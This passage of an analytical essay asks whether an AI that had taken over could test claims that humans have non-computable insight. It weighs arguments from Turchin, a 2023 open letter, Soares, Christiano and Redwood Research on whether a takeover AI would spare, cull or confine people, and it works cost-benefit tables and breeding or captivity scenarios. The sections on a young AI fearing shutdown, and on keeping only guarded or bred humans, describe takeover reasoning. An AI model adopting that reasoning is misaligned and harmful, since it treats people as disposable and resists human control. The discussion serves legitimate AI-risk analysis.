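Suppose, for example, the theory is that a certain woman always correctly says at which step a program halts, or that it never does. No program can derive all her answers in advance, but the AI can test them. If she says a program halts at step 5,000, the AI can run it for 5,000 steps. If she says it never halts, the AI can leave it running in the background. The AI will eventually discover any mistake she makes.

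The test depends on her giving the number of steps. If she answered only "halts" or "never halts", the AI might never discover that a "halts" was false. Kelly and Schulte prove a general version of this problem. When each question has only finitely many possible answers, no program can refute with certainty a theory whose predictions are non-computable. Suppose a program could do this for a theory that predicts every yes-or-no answer. It would eventually reject every list of answers that departed from the theory. Another program could then try all possible lists, of greater and greater length, until every list not yet rejected gave the same answer to the first question. That answer would be the theory's prediction, and the same procedure would work for every other question, so the predictions would be computable.

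If she gives only yes-or-no answers, the AI can still use a weaker test. It rejects the theory by default, but briefly accepts it each time the earliest unconfirmed "halts" is confirmed. If a program she said would never halt does halt, the AI rejects the theory for good. If she has made any mistake, the AI eventually stops accepting the theory. If she is always right, it alternates between accepting and rejecting the theory forever. Kelly and Schulte's results imply that no program can improve on this by settling permanently on acceptance if and only if she is always right.

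Even the test with step numbers may take a very long time. If she says "never halts" about a program that stops after a trillion steps, her answer already contradicts the theory, but the AI has to run a trillion steps to find out. An ideal Bayesian reasoner gives a theory probability zero as soon as the data contradict it, which here would require knowing immediately that the program halts. For a more extreme theory, Kelly and Schulte prove that no Bayesian reasoner could match their program on every possible series of data, even with a halting oracle. Each such reasoner would still assign probability 1 to its own success, and Kelly and Schulte leave open whether that is good enough.

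These tests could expose a false oracle, but real people would quickly fail them because everyone makes mistakes. Penrose's claim allows for such mistakes, so the AI would need statistics to detect an imperfect ability.

### A blinded trial

The AI could run a trial like this.

1. It collects programs whose behaviour it knows. It has run some of them until they halted, and it has proved that the others never will. It can add programs that it has not settled yet and score them if it settles them later.
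2. It matches the programs for length and style, so that nothing superficial gives the answer away.
3. For each question, it tosses a coin to decide whether to show a program that halts or one that doesn't.
4. People give their verdicts without using computers, and nobody who talks to them knows the answers.
5. The AI fixes the number of questions and the scoring before it starts.

Without the coin toss, someone could exploit the checking problem by always saying "never halts" about difficult programs, and she would rarely be caught. In this trial she would score about 50%.

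The trial can rule out guesswork quickly, because the chance of guessing 20 answers in a row correctly is 1 in 1,048,576. People do not need perfect scores. Someone who guesses has about 1 chance in 570 of getting at least 65 out of 100 right, and about 1 chance in 7 billion of getting at least 600 out of 1,000.

Another rival explanation, besides guesswork, is that people use good rules of thumb that a program could also use. For example, they might notice that a counter only goes up, or that a loop can end only if two numbers become equal, but the numbers keep moving apart. Suppose the AI starts with the credences in the middle column below, and people then answer 20 questions correctly. For simplicity, the second and third explanations both imply that people get every question in the trial right.

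| Explanation | Before the trial | After 20 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 98.9% | less than 0.01% |
| Computable skill | 1% | 90.9% |
| Non-computable ability | 0.1% | 9.1% |

The trial raised the AI's credence in a non-computable ability about ninetyfold, but another thousand right answers would hardly change it. Computable skill and non-computable ability predict those answers equally well, so computable skill would remain ten times as likely.

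To tell non-computable insight from computable skill, the AI would need questions on which computable skill fails, and it has trouble finding any. The AI is itself a program, so whenever it knows the correct answer, a program has found that answer. The best questions for revealing a non-computable ability would ask whether a program halts when it never does but the AI can't find a proof of this, and without a proof the AI can never score the answers.

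The AI can at least make the questions very hard. Leitsch and colleagues suggest using problems that are easy to set and check but hard to solve. For example, the AI could encrypt a long message with a key whose first binary digit it chose by tossing a coin. It could then ask whether the codebreaking program from the earlier example halts, which happens only if some key beginning with 0 works. The AI knows the answer because it chose the key. A halting oracle would always be right, but no known program could do noticeably better than guessing in any reasonable time.

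People would almost certainly score about 50% on these. Banks and armies rely on people being unable to break such codes by insight. If people got 20 right, the AI would have discovered something astonishing, although they might just be using a fast method of codebreaking that nobody had written down.

A follower of Penrose could object that a random key gives people nothing to understand. People are supposed to grasp reasons through insight, and there is no reason why the key should begin with 0. The objection is fair, but it means the trial has to use programs that run forever for a reason someone could grasp. Rules of thumb and computer proofs also work best on those programs.

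Neal (1990), in *Re: Another letter to the New York Review*, imagines a result that would be harder to dismiss: Penrose announces that he can solve the word problem for semigroups. The problem, which is non-computable, is to determine whether certain rules for replacing groups of letters can turn one string of letters into another. People send him examples, and he answers all of them, taking only reasonably longer over bigger ones. Whenever anyone later finds the true answer, his answer proves correct, even where the proof is very subtle. Neal thinks it would then be quite reasonable to conclude that Penrose can perform non-computable operations.

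Such a record would make ordinary rules of thumb a less likely explanation. Leitsch and colleagues say that if a source's answering time did not depend on how complex the proofs were, it would behave in a structurally different way from computable proof systems, though this would not verify that it was a hypercomputer. An undiscovered program could still have produced the record, and how seriously to take that possibility would depend on the AI's starting credences. Nobody has produced such a record so far, and on the smallest busy beaver machines, people get stuck on the same cases as programs.

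### Why the record matters more than its explanation

The AI could make use of Neal's imaginary Penrose without first settling whether his insight is computable. Customs officers use dogs because dogs find drugs, and they did so long before anyone understood how a dog's nose works. If Penrose kept answering correctly, and with fewer resources than any other source, the AI would have reason to consult him. That would be just as true if his brain turned out to be running a clever program. A proof that his brain was non-computable would not make his answers worth having if his record was poor.

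The AI can find out how far people's reliability extends only by testing them on harder and harder questions. Knowing whether their ability is computable is not enough, because a non-computable ability could extend to cases that defeat every program and still fail on others. A rule of thumb will fail somewhere, but a computable skill can be reliable on every question the AI will ever ask. Taranovsky notes that a weak hypercomputer, which some program can imitate, may have almost all the practical benefits of a full one.

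If the AI thought people's skill was computable, it might try to write a program to replace them, and if it thought otherwise, it might build a device or grow tissue with the same skill. In either case, it would have reason to keep consulting people only until a replacement performed as well as they did. Calling the ability "non-computable" therefore gives the AI no reason to consult people beyond their record and how hard they are to replace.

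Some answers will never become part of the record. Chow imagines asking an alleged hypercomputer whether a search for a contradiction in a very strong set theory would ever halt, and it prints "No". He asks whether this should increase our confidence in the set theory, in the machine, or in neither. If an AI is unsure about both, the answer can raise its confidence in both. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that the theory is consistent and 50% sure that a human adviser is reliable, and that an unreliable adviser would say "never halts" half the time. When she says it, the AI's confidence in the theory rises to about 96% and its confidence in her to about 64%. But its confidence in her rises only because she agreed with what it already thought likely. If its credence in the theory had been 50%, her answer would have given it no evidence about whether she was reliable.

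### Witnesses who want to survive

People whose survival depended on having a special ability would have a motive to claim it even if they didn't have it. Testimony is evidence only to the extent that people would be more likely to give it if it were true. Suppose they would claim the ability 99% of the time if they had it and 90% of the time if they did not. Hearing the claim should then raise an AI's credence that they have it from 1% to about 1.1%.

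Lucas and Penrose made their claims decades before any AI could threaten anyone, so the AI has no reason to suspect that they made them to save their lives. But their testimony adds little to their published arguments, which the AI can assess for itself. Most of the logicians who examined those arguments were not convinced, and they had no such motive either.

An argument can be valid even if fear motivates it, and the blinded trial does not depend on anyone's honesty. But the AI would have to choose the questions itself, because people could otherwise offer only problems they had already solved. Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, study a similar danger with forecasters. Someone who knows nothing about what she is predicting may choose her forecasts strategically, and a test is useless if she is likely to pass it. The AI would also have to make sure that nobody had a hidden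 computer.

People who wanted to survive would also have a motive to keep their methods secret. If a woman explained the rule of thumb behind her successes, the AI could put it in a program and stop asking her. She would be safer saying that she just sees the answer. An AI that understood this would not take her failure to explain her method as a sign that the method was non-computable.

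## Whether a small chance of usefulness would protect humans

An AI could test people for years and still be unable to rule out that they can do something no program can. Alexey Turchin thinks this doubt might be enough to save them. He expects any AI that wants to improve itself to read what people have written about AI, so his *Message to Any Future AI* (2021; earlier version 2017) offers it around 40 reasons to spare humanity, whatever its goals are.

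One of the reasons is Penrose's theory, which Turchin takes to mean that consciousness is a special kind of quantum computer. (Penrose thinks that even a quantum computer would not be enough.) An AI might find a use for one later, so Turchin suggests that it preserve humans and even give them creative tasks. The AI doesn't have to believe the theory, because Turchin says that a probability of about 0.001 would make claims like this one effective. He doesn't rate them any higher himself.

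Turchin also reports a Facebook comment in which Yudkowsky put the probability that human consciousness is beyond any Turing machine at less than 1%. Turchin thinks an AI that accepted this estimate would already be much safer. But "less than 1%" is only an upper limit, so it is also consistent with a probability of one in a billion.

Such a small probability might be enough because supporting people would take very little of a powerful AI's resources. Turchin puts the International Space Station at 300 tons for six people and assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons per person. A habitat for all of humanity would then weigh about 100 billion tons. Earth weighs 60 billion times as much and makes up about half of the easily available solid material in the inner Solar System, so the habitat would use less than one part in 100 billion (10^-11) of that material.

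The AI's decision to keep humans also depends on how much non-computable insight would be worth to it. If the probability that humans have this ability is 0.001 and keeping them takes 10^-11 of the AI's resources, keeping them is worthwhile only if the ability would be worth more than 10^-8 of those resources. A halting oracle would be worth far more than that, but an assurance that a few Gödel sentences are true would probably be worth less. Turchin puts the value of humans, from all their possible uses together, at 1% of the value of everything the AI has, but he does not explain how he arrived at this figure.

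He concedes that the argument from Penrose works only on what he calls a young AI, one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. A young AI would not know whether human minds use unusual physics, but a mature one could investigate the mechanism and exploit it without humans.

This concession causes a problem with timing, because the figure of 10^-11 describes a mature AI with the Solar System at its disposal. A young AI is in much more danger from people, who might switch it off, and Turchin estimates that this would be a billion times worse for it than going without their atoms. By the time keeping people takes up so little of its resources, the AI can find out whether Penrose was right.

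Turchin answers that killing people would be a poor way for a young AI to protect itself. An attack would provoke resistance, and the AI could instead make itself indestructible or win people over by selling them treatments for ageing. That is reasonable advice, but following it would protect people whether or not they had special insight. A young AI would also need people for ordinary work, such as running power stations and chip factories. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker expects AIs to become able to sustain themselves fairly late. Until then, a one-in-a-thousand chance that Penrose is right adds almost nothing to the reasons an AI already has to keep people.

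### Keeping people just in case

James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller made a more general case in a 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence. They argued that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and that it might learn of a use for humans. If it had killed them by then, bringing them back could take more resources than keeping them alive would have. They asked an AI determined to kill everyone to at least make sure first that it could recreate them. *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), a reworked version of the letter, asks future AIs to be kind to Earth-based life in general.

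Option value is economists' term for the benefit of leaving a choice open. Suppose that keeping people for ten years uses up 10 units of whatever an AI wants, and that it sees a 1% chance of finding a use for them worth 5,000 units in that time. The expected gain is 50 units, more than the 10 it gives up, so it should keep them. If it searches for ten years and finds nothing, it might put the chance for the next ten years at 0.1%. The expected gain would then be 5 units, less than the 10 it gives up, so it should stop keeping them.

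One reader answered the letter in the role of an AI that cares only about making squiggles. The AI agreed to keep humans in some form while it was unsure, since that would take few resources. But it expected to work out the best strategy soon and warned them not to count on its uncertainty lasting.

If people's track record was poor, any non-computable insight the AI still thought they might have would never have made a difference to anything it wanted. This would be true even if, as a defender of the hope could argue, the AI could never rule out such insight.

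Even a lasting doubt would not require the AI to keep eight billion people. Vladimir Slepnev told Turchin, in an email printed with the article, that arguments from humanity's intellectual value justify keeping only "a handful of humans as lab rats". A critic of the 2023 letter made the same point by noting that people can conserve three-toed sloths without supporting a billion of them. Turchin estimates that a small group would need a single space base of a few thousand tons at most, and that a few milligrams of advanced computer memory could hold the information about humanity.

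If the AI must kill people, Turchin asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them. If Penrose is right, a scan might not be enough, because an ordinary computer simulating the brain would lack the non-computable physics, whereas frozen cells would not have this problem. A commenter on Turchin's article suggested storing a few million samples of DNA, or eggs and sperm, from which an AI could restart humanity whenever it liked. Keeping that option open would take almost no resources, and the AI could do it even if everyone now alive died.

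### People as something to study

*AI Needs Us?*, an online essay, argues that an AI that wanted to know as much as possible would keep people for the information they provide. The only way to learn what some processes will do is to let them run, and the essay suggests that human society is one of these. It compares society to a game of billiards, where predicting a ball's ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every particle in the universe. A perfect simulation of humanity would be as complicated as humanity itself, so the essay argues that the AI would do better to keep humans and watch them.

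This argument does not depend on Lucas or Penrose, because a process can be computable and still have no shortcut. Its weakness is that it applies to almost everything. One reader replied that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so the same AI might turn people into computers to do that. The essay's author answered that an AI would rather study something more complex than pi. But the essay relies on Kolmogorov complexity, and by that measure random noise is more complex than people. Another reader pointed out that an AI could design objects of study more interesting than anything that already existed.

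Turchin suggests that an AI would want to simulate human history to estimate what kinds of alien AI it might meet in space. A reader of *AI Needs Us?* agreed that the AI would need some real people to calibrate such simulations, but added that it would no longer need humans once the calibration was finished.

### Small probabilities on both sides

Turchin acknowledges that most of his message resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that betting on God is rational even if God probably does not exist, because the possible reward is infinite. An AI might refuse all bets of this kind, since otherwise anyone could manipulate it by inventing a large enough reward. Turchin accepts that his message would not work on such an AI.

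An AI that did take small probabilities seriously would have to consider that people might be either useful or dangerous in ways it had not thought of. Turchin replies that the two cases are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later but may be unable to bring them back once it has killed them.

But sparing people can have irreversible results too. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to prevent this.

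The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a reply to the essay. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. With so little at stake, even a tiny preference for keeping or killing people would determine what the AI did. Christiano was mainly thinking of an AI that cared slightly about people, but the same arithmetic applies to one that found them slightly useful.

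### An example with numbers

According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an AI with all the power and no reason to keep humans would kill them, probably as a by-product of its industrial growth. An extremely small reason could prevent this. The reasons usually proposed are the AI's own preferences, or trade with aliens or others who care about humans. A chance that people have non-computable insight might be another.

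Suppose an AI has taken control of Earth and expects to spread to many other stars. It has these credences:

1. People have an ability that no program has: 0.001, as Turchin asks.
2. If so, the ability answers questions that matter to the AI: 0.1.
3. If so, no device, brain tissue or better program could do nearly as well: 0.1.
4. If so, the AI can tell people's right answers from their wrong ones well enough to use them: 0.1.

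Each credence is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so the AI can multiply them to get one in a million. Suppose also that, if all four claims are true, people would improve on the best substitute by an amount worth 1% of everything the AI could eventually have. The expected benefit is 1% of a millionth, or 10 billionths, of that total. All these figures except the first credence are guesses.

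The costs come to about 2.45 billionths:

- **Land and delay:** 1 billionth. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and that leaving Earth habitable would probably cost less than a billionth of its eventual resources.
- **Energy:** 0.45 billionths. This is the share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth, according to MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. For an AI with many stars, the true share would be much smaller.
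- **Risk:** 1 billionth. This takes Christiano's upper limit for the chance of serious trouble and assumes that the AI would lose everything.

With these numbers, the AI should keep everyone, but the answer changes easily. The table gives the AI's gains and losses in billionths of its eventual resources.

| Change to the example | Expected benefit | Cost | Worth keeping everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
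| None | 10 | 2.45 | Yes |
| Credence in the ability is 0.01 | 100 | 2.45 | Yes |
| Credence in the ability is 0.0001 | 1 | 2.45 | No |
| People improve on the substitute by only 0.1% | 1 | 2.45 | No |
| The substitute is as good as people | 0 | 2.45 | No |
| People have a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI | 10 | 1,001.45 | No |
| Delay costs the AI a millionth of its resources | 10 | 1,001.45 | No |

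An impatient AI could lose that much from delay. The loss could be even greater if several AIs were racing for the same resources, because a small head start might decide which one got them. The loss would also be much greater for an AI that could never leave the inner Solar System, since Earth contains so much of the solid material there.

Someone more hopeful could reasonably set the last three credences at 0.5 instead of 0.1, because if people had an ability beyond every program, it might well be useful and hard to replace. This change raises the expected benefit from 10 to 1,250 billionths. Nobody can estimate these credences to within a factor of ten, and a factor of five is enough to reverse the answer in the original example.

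The example also leaves out the danger that someone who could answer halting questions could use the same ability to work out the AI's encryption keys. In the original example, the AI expects to gain 7.55 billionths by keeping everyone. This gain disappears if people with the ability would have more than about 1 chance in 130,000 of using it to defeat the AI.

The AI could also keep only some people. Suppose a thousand people in a guarded habitat would give it the same answers as eight billion people on Earth, and keeping them would reduce its gain by only 0.01 billionths. It would then gain 9.99 billionths, compared with 7.55 from keeping everyone. It should keep everyone only if a thousand people would provide less than about three-quarters of the benefit.

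Even a clear gain of a few billionths might not lead an AI to act. Redwood Research notes that people and organisations rarely manage to act on extremely small priorities that need few resources and have little to do with their other work, although an AI might be better at this.

### Which people an AI would keep, and how

If the ability is a general human understanding, as Penrose believes, almost any thousand people would be enough. If only outstanding mathematicians have it, the AI would have reason to keep them and perhaps their children. In both cases, the AI would not need most people.

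The people an AI kept might not live well. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers an AI that loves symmetry. Rather than keep humans because their left and right sides match, it could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it had to use humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using as few resources as possible.

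The supplement compares this with chicken farming. Hens are still the most efficient way to produce eggs. Because factory farms care mainly about the number of eggs, many hens live in terrible conditions. Breeders have also made some modern chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens as well as eggs.

Farmers keep hens because no machine can yet replace them, and some people hope an AI would keep humans for their non-computable insight for the same reason. But an AI that kept people for their correct verdicts about programs would have reason to select those who gave the most verdicts for the least food, and to breed from them. One participant in an online discussion of Lucas's argument imagined farms where people spent most of their lives judging Gödel sentences, until the machines found a way to isolate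 the soul.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not need people for the variety of their ideas, because it could design many kinds of AI mind that could differ from one another far more than people do and use less energy. A non-computable human ability would be an exception if none of those minds could have it, but people would then be worth keeping only for that ability.

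A reader of the 2023 letter worried that such appeals trade the risk of extinction for the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, and was not sure that any of the letter's arguments would encourage an AI to give people lives worth living. Turchin was more optimistic. When Slepnev mentioned lab rats, Turchin replied that being one might feel like living in an extremely interesting and beautiful simulation. But an AI that wanted only answers would have no reason to make the simulation beautiful unless beauty improved the answers. Another of Turchin's correspondents feared that people would become cattle, perhaps living in luxury but with almost no say in their future.

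### Whether insight needs freedom

Mathematicians may stop having ideas if they are unhappy, unlike hens, which can still lay eggs. Mathematicians need years of education, and most also rely on curiosity, rest and conversation with colleagues. If insight depends on these things, an AI would have to provide them to get it, and the best way to keep people would no longer be the one that uses the fewest resources.

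Historical cases only partly support this reply. In 1940 the French mathematician André Weil, while in prison in Rouen, found the main idea for one of his best-known results, which is related to the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote to his wife that the work was going so well that he might have to arrange to be locked up for a few months every year. Andrei Tupolev designed a successful Soviet bomber as a prisoner in a secret police design bureau. Captivity did not end either man's insight, but both had been educated outside prison and neither spent his life there, so their cases do not show that people raised in captivity could do the same.

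The difficulty of checking people's answers gives an AI a better reason to treat them well, since it would be safer to rely on people who wanted to help. Tupolev's jailers could find out whether his aircraft flew, but a prisoner who gave false verdicts about programs might never be caught. Even if the AI mixed in questions with known answers and punished mistakes, the prisoner might still lie about the few questions that seemed important.

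However, people can want to help without being free. The AI could raise them to enjoy the work, without knowledge of any other life. A. Nobody, an essayist who expects AI to wipe out humanity, thinks people could realistically survive only as the AI's caretakers. Such caretakers might be comfortable and willing but unable to leave.

Full freedom would also have drawbacks for the AI. Free people could build a rival AI, refuse to answer questions, or spend their time on things that don't help it. If insight faded without some freedom, the AI would have reason to allow only as much as insight required. The best outcome this argument supports is something like a small, closely guarded university town. Its residents might have good libraries and interesting colleagues, but the AI would decide who lived there and whether they could have children.

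### Why trade would not guarantee a living

Some people expect humans to survive by trading with AIs, even if AIs are better at everything. They rely on the economic principle of comparative advantage, which MIRI illustrates with two imaginary countries:

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but both countries can still gain from trade. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country ends up with the same food, but Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

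The principle shows that both sides can gain from trade, but it does not guarantee that either can earn enough to live on. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay that is optimistic about wages, accepts this. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of feeding them. Europe's horse population has fallen by 90% since 1890, according to Our World in Data.

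The principle also assumes that the stronger side lets the weaker side live and keep its land. An AI might get more from Earth's sunlight by using it directly than by leaving it to people and buying what they produced. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, rejects the common view that humans ignore ants because the powerful have no need to trade with the weak. An AI and a human could discuss a deal, which a human and an ant cannot, but that does not stop the stronger side from taking what it wants.

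A truly non-computable ability would put people in a stronger position than horses, because an AI could not get the same answers elsewhere. Sellers with no competitors can usually charge high prices, but only if they can refuse to sell. People who depended on an AI for food and air would take a great risk by refusing, and the AI could keep them alive and give them nothing more.
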